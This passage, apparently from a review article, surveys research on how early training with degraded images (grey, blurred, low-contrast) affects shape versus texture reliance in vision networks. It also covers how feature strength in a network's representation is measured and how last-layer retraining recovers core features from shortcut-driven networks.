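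### Colour and blur have different lasting effects

Cheon and Paik's schedule builds on research by Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues. In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024), Vogelsang and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on grey images followed by colour ones, on colour images only, or on colour images followed by grey ones, according to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*.

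The network that started with grey images recognised objects well with or without colour. The one that started with colour images did worse on grey images, even though it had trained on them more recently. The grey-first network had learned to use brightness, and this changed little when colour was introduced.

The paper also compared the networks with children in India who had gained sight through cataract surgery and so missed the early period of poor colour vision. These children lost more accuracy than other children when pictures were grey. In *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, Wallis and Martin (2025) argue that this difference comes from measuring the loss in percentage points. Some of the other children scored close to 100 percent, where a small change in accuracy can reflect a large change in ability. On their log-odds scale, a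 rise from 90 to 95 percent is almost four times as large as a rise from 50 to 55 percent. Their reanalysis favoured a model in which both groups depended equally on colour. This result weakens the comparison with people but does not affect the simulations.

Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, compared the effects of removing colour and blurring images early in training. They trained AlexNet on degraded images for 50 epochs and then normal ones for another 50, and also tested the reverse order. Starting with degraded images gave the best overall performance across blurred and sharp images, while the reverse order did not have this advantage. The benefit was larger for colour than for blur. Networks trained only on grey images also recognised colour images well, so later training on colour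 images may change the features of a network that starts in grey very little. Sharp images, by contrast, contain fine detail that a network trained on blur has not yet learned to use.

Lowering the learning rate when the images improved preserved slightly more of the early benefit, by up to six percentage points. These experiments tested how well networks perform without colour or detail, not which feature they rely on when features conflict, so they are only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

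Other experiments with blur found even less lasting benefit. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) reduced the blur over 40 epochs and then used only sharp images for 20. The networks ended up hardly more tolerant of blur than networks that had never trained on it, even though the learning rate in the sharp stage was only a hundredth of its initial value. Mixing blurred and sharp images throughout training made networks much more tolerant of blur, but only slightly reduced their preference for texture. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Avberšek and colleagues similarly found that networks kept the benefits of early blur only if blurred images remained in the training data.

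Removing colour and detail together had a more lasting effect on shape preference. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025), AlexNet trained for 100 epochs on grey, low-resolution images and then for 100 on normal ones, at a constant learning rate. It still classified images by shape rather than texture much more often than a network trained on normal images for all 200 epochs.

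The researchers then disabled filters in the first layer, starting with those least sensitive to colour. Disabling fewer than a quarter of them removed the shape preference entirely, while disabling the same number of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect. The network thus still depended on the kind of filters that the early images had encouraged.

In the experiment with stylised photographs, by contrast, the shape preference disappeared after further training on ordinary images. That network had started from ordinary ImageNet weights, so it probably already had filters for natural textures and could easily go back to using them. AlexNet began its training on grey, blurred images and had no such filters. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

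### Removing texture through low contrast

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that the type of degradation matters in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They simulated the development of human vision from birth to age 25 within one training run, with separate schedules for blur, colour and contrast sensitivity. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they split each image into wave patterns of different widths and deleted the weak ones, lowering the threshold for deletion as training progressed. In their analysis, the strong patterns mainly carried an object's overall structure, while the weak ones carried texture with little coherent shape.

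The table shows the resulting shape bias on conflict images.

| Features that developed gradually | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Poor contrast sensitivity had a much larger effect than blur, as expected if degradation helps by removing texture while preserving shape. Each score comes from a single network, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance. A different test, in which shapes were hidden in the arrangement of a scene, supports the result. A version of the schedule that favoured shape raised recognition of the hidden shapes from 8.7 to 36.2 percent.

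Lu and colleagues also trained a network on the same levels of degradation in shuffled order. It preferred shape less than a network that followed the developmental order, so the benefit did not come only from seeing a variety of degraded images. However, the degradation faded over the course of the run, and no long stage of ordinary training followed. The experiment therefore supports an effect of order but cannot establish how long that effect would last if texture were a reliable cue in later training.

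### A direct test

None of these experiments varied the type of cue and the type of degradation independently while keeping the later stage the same. Cheon and Paik, for instance, removed colour and sharpness together, so we cannot separate the two effects in their overall result. Researchers could give one set of digits a colour cue and another a fine grey texture, make both cues equally reliable, and start training with either grey or blurred images. All the networks would then train on clean images with the cue restored.

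If degrading early images helps only by removing the cue, training first on grey images should reduce reliance on colour but not on texture, and training first on blurred images should do the reverse. The colours would need equal brightness, or grey images would retain some of the colour cue. The blur would need to remove the texture without hiding the digits. If training first on grey images also reduced reliance on the grey texture, degrading early images would have some benefit beyond removing the cue.

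## What training order leaves in the network's internal representation

A conflict test measures which feature decides a network's answer, but not what else its representation contains. Early training could affect both how strongly the representation encodes each feature and how much weight the final classifier gives it. A network that has gone back to following texture may still have better shape features because of its early training, even if it gives the same answers as a network without them.

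### Measuring the strength of a feature

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured a feature's strength by the variance it explains. They recorded the activity of the units just before the output for many inputs, and used linear regression to predict this activity from the value of a single feature. Let φ(*x*) be the activity on input *x*, measured from its average, and let φ̂(*x*) be the prediction. The variance explained is

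$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varphi(x) - \hat\varphi(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varphi(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a layer has two units. One outputs +3 or −3 depending on the texture, and the other outputs +1 or −1 depending on the shape. If texture and shape are unrelated, texture explains 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, of the layer's variance, and shape explains 10 percent. A final classifier could still classify shape perfectly using only the second unit.

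### Learning the hard feature first

Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network with four hidden layers to report two independent features of a list of binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard feature was the parity of four other inputs, meaning whether an odd number of them were on. The network learned to report both perfectly on new examples. A follow-up article, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the network's internal representation, and the hard feature only about 5 percent.

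The network learned the easy feature almost immediately. The variance this feature explained kept growing long after accuracy on it had peaked, especially while the network was learning the hard feature, a parity. To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they had learned it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the parity narrowed the gap in explained variance, but the easy feature still explained more. The parity explained more variance when training on the easy feature began, but the easy feature soon overtook it.

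The size of the remaining gap depends on how the representation of the parity is measured. A network can compute a parity in steps, for instance by first counting how many of the four inputs are on. A unit that responds to this count takes different values when one input is on and when three are, although both counts are odd, and a regression on the parity alone doesn't capture that difference. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate indicator for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four inputs, which captures any function of them. The easy feature still explained much more variance when the network had learned both features together, but the gap disappeared when it had learned the hard feature first, with a slight bias towards the hard feature in some cases.

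This second measure favors the hard feature, because functions of four binary inputs can vary in 15 independent ways and the parity is only one of them. Even in an untrained network, the 16 patterns explained more variance than the easy feature. The comparison between training orders is more reliable, because the same measure shows a large gap in one order and none in the other. Training order therefore changed how much of the network's activity depended on the hard feature's inputs, although the networks gave the same correct answers in either order.

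The gap was larger in deeper networks, just as depth enlarged a head start in the deep linear models. But a network does not always represent the feature it learns first most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues also trained image networks to name the colour, texture and shape of an object. Plain convolutional networks learned colour first and represented it most strongly. Residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers, also learned colour first but represented shape most strongly by the end of training. This preference reversed when the images contained two other objects that the network had to ignore.

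Each network in these experiments had to report every feature through a separate output, so it could not use one feature in place of another, as it can when a shortcut cue and the core feature predict the same label. Lampinen and colleagues' results therefore show how training order affects a representation when the network has to learn both features, but they do not test whether a network chooses a shortcut.

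### Strong features and later learning

A feature that explains little of the variance in a network's activity can still be essential to its answers. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added this difference to the network's activity on test inputs or subtracted it. They could reverse the network's answer about either the easy or the hard feature without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected if that feature takes up less of the activity.

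In the 2025 article, Lampinen and colleagues conclude that variance is a poor guide to a feature's importance. By a standard measure of similarity between representations, two networks that compute parities can look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only easy features. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. Comparing the representations of networks whose early training differed could therefore miss a difference in what they compute, or find a difference in representation that doesn't affect their answers.

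Strength matters more when a new classifier can use either feature. Lampinen and colleagues froze several of their trained networks and fitted new classifiers to predict a new label from the networks' activity. The easy and hard features each predicted this label independently and with equal reliability. The new classifiers relied on both features equally when reliability was low, and increasingly favoured the easy one as reliability rose.

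The two-weight model suggests that later training picks up a feature more easily when the network already represents it strongly. In the layer with two units, the texture signal is three times as large as the shape signal, so a new classifier trained from zero on perfectly reliable features would get nine-tenths of its output from texture. When both features are unreliable, the classifier benefits from using both, because each provides information that the other lacks. Early training could affect later reliance in this way, but Lampinen and colleagues do not report this test separately for each training order. It is therefore unknown whether learning the hard feature first would have weakened the preference for the easy one.

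### Fitting a texture rule on a frozen encoder

Park and colleagues ran their frozen-encoder tests at several levels of texture reliability and averaged the results over ten representations for the digits and seven for the photographs. Each classifier was a logistic regression, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the features. The table shows how the classifiers' answers on conflict images changed with the texture's reliability.

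| Reliability *p* | Digits: conflict accuracy | Digits: cue choice | Photographs: conflict accuracy | Photographs: cue choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 58.9% | 5.1% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 9.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 0.50 | 50.5% | 17.4% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 1.00 | 0.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

About two-thirds of the fall in conflict accuracy on digits, and three-quarters of the fall on photographs, came between *p* = 0.75 and *p* = 1. The texture's information about the class also rises most in this range, and at *p* = 1 no training example contradicts the texture rule. The slope that Park and colleagues report for photographs, −0.187 per unit of reliability, matches the published averages for the four lower levels alone. Including *p* = 1, and therefore this drop, would give a slope of about −0.45.

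The effect of reliability persisted when other parts of the test changed. The order of the results stayed the same when the penalty on large classifier weights varied over a thousandfold range, and also when the digit representations were compressed to 128 numbers. On photographs, the effect appeared with both the weakest and the strongest texture overlays. With the weakest, conflict accuracy fell from 70.4 percent at *p* = 0.10 to 28.2 percent at *p* = 1. With the strongest, it fell from 52.0 to 7.8 percent. A more visible texture increased reliance at each reliability level tested.

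When a 50-layer network replaced the vision transformer as the encoder, comparing classifiers with similar matched accuracy gave much the same result. Clean images at *p* = 0.25 and degraded images at *p* = 1 gave matched accuracies within 1.2 points of each other, but conflict accuracy was 38 to 40 points higher for the clean images. These pairs differ in image quality as well as reliability, so comparing two sets of clean images would isolate reliability better.

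Reliance also depended on how much information about the object the encoder represented. Texture was easy to decode from all the digit representations, but shape was not, and conflict accuracy at low reliability was higher where shape was easier to decode. In the two photograph experiments, at *p* = 0.75, classifiers on frozen encoders followed the texture on 29.3 percent of conflict images, compared with 74.7 percent for the networks that Park and colleagues trained in full. This large difference may have arisen because most of the frozen encoders had already learned to represent objects, which gave their classifiers a good alternative to the texture.

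These tests provide no evidence about the effect of timing, because the encoders were fixed and the texture's reliability stayed constant while Park and colleagues fitted each classifier. The digit average includes raw pixels and two networks with random weights, which have no training history. The article sometimes calls the reliability in these tests "early", but the tests had no later stage.

### Recovering the core feature with a new classifier

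If a network represents the core feature but gives it too little weight, replacing the final classifier may be enough to correct its reliance on a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues developed a form of last-layer retraining called deep feature reweighting. They train the whole network normally on data that contain the shortcut, then freeze the encoder and fit a new final classifier on a small dataset in which the cue no longer predicts the label. In the two-weight model, refitting the classifier is equivalent to switching to a decorrelated cue.

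They tested how much a shortcut-driven network had learned about the core feature, using stacked pictures like those of Murali and colleagues. The cue was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the core feature was the lower picture, for example a coat or a dress. When the cue was perfectly reliable, the network misclassified every image in its worst combination of cue and core feature. But a new classifier fitted on the network's frozen representation identified the core feature with high accuracy, including when the lower picture was a handwritten 7 or 9.

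A network with a conflict accuracy of zero may therefore still have learned something about the core feature. Park and colleagues' photograph networks all followed the texture on every conflict image after 48 biased epochs, but their representations could still retain some of the benefit of an unreliable early texture. Fitting new classifiers to these representations, using images with decorrelated textures, would show whether the networks that started at *p* = 0.10 still represented the objects better than those that started at *p* = 1.

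Kirichenko and colleagues also applied the method to four standard benchmarks, starting from pretrained networks. They scored each classifier on the combination of class and cue where it did worst.

| Task | Misleading cue | Original classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird or waterbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
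| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, a modest drop for a correction that leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

The same idea may explain what happened to the network that trained on stylised photographs and then on ordinary ones. Its shape bias returned to normal, but it kept some other benefits. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such a network can have good shape features while its last layer still gives more weight to texture. If that happened here, the later stage changed how the network used its features more than which features it had.

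### The data for the new classifier matter more than the method

Some earlier results seemed to show that last-layer retraining helps even if the new data contain the same correlation as the original training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that fresh data let the new classifier find a max-margin solution that avoids the cue. Their experiments did not support this, because the new classifiers had not converged to that solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. This is consistent with the slow rotation seen in simple linear models.

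Hill and colleagues then varied the correlation separately in the data for the whole network and in the data for the new classifier. In the two-class tasks, the correlations they tested correspond to cue reliabilities from about 0.95 down to chance. They also trained comparison networks on both datasets together, so that retraining had no advantage from extra examples. Retraining clearly helped only when the cue was less reliable in the new classifier's data than in the original training data, and it lowered worst-group accuracy when the cue was more reliable there.

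For a given reliability in the new data, the retrained networks scored about as well as networks trained in full at that reliability. The agreement was closest for toxic comments. This suggests that the cue's reliability during the original training had little lasting effect on how well a new classifier could perform. The result may not extend to networks trained from random weights, because all of these started from pretrained weights. The original data also always contained some conflicting examples, so representing the core feature remained useful during training.

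### Where a new classifier fails

In experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, the core feature was a photograph of a car or a truck and the cue was a 0 or 1. When the cue was perfectly reliable during the original training, a new classifier could not recover the core feature with high accuracy, but it could when the cue was 99 percent reliable. Even a small share of conflicting examples during the original training can therefore make a large difference to what the representation contains.

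LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network shows how a cue can prevent recovery of the core feature. Their theorem shows that when the cue is almost perfectly reliable, its weight comes to dominate every hidden unit, so the cue alone determines which units are active on nearly all inputs. Among examples with the same cue value, each active unit then computes a linear function of the other inputs. A new final classifier can only add these functions together, and no linear function of *x*₁ and *x*₂ reproduces XOR. They did not test retraining the final classifier, but their proof implies that it would fail here because the network never learned the core feature.

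In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, when the cue was less reliable, the network formed two groups of units, one with large weights on XOR and the other with large weights on the cue. This makes reliance on the cue easier to correct, because a new classifier can reduce the weight of the second group without losing the first. They found that last-layer retraining works this way in their networks.

Recovery can also be incomplete when the core feature is present but the cue affects many of the same units, as was probably the case for the yellow square in networks with frozen layers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained classifiers were still susceptible to misleading cues.

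Changing the last layer alone also reduces a network's reliance on texture in ordinary photographs only partly. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new final classifier for an ImageNet network on stylised photographs, which raised its shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for the network trained entirely on such photographs. The new classifier could make more use of the shape features the network already had, but most of the difference depended on changing the earlier layers as well.
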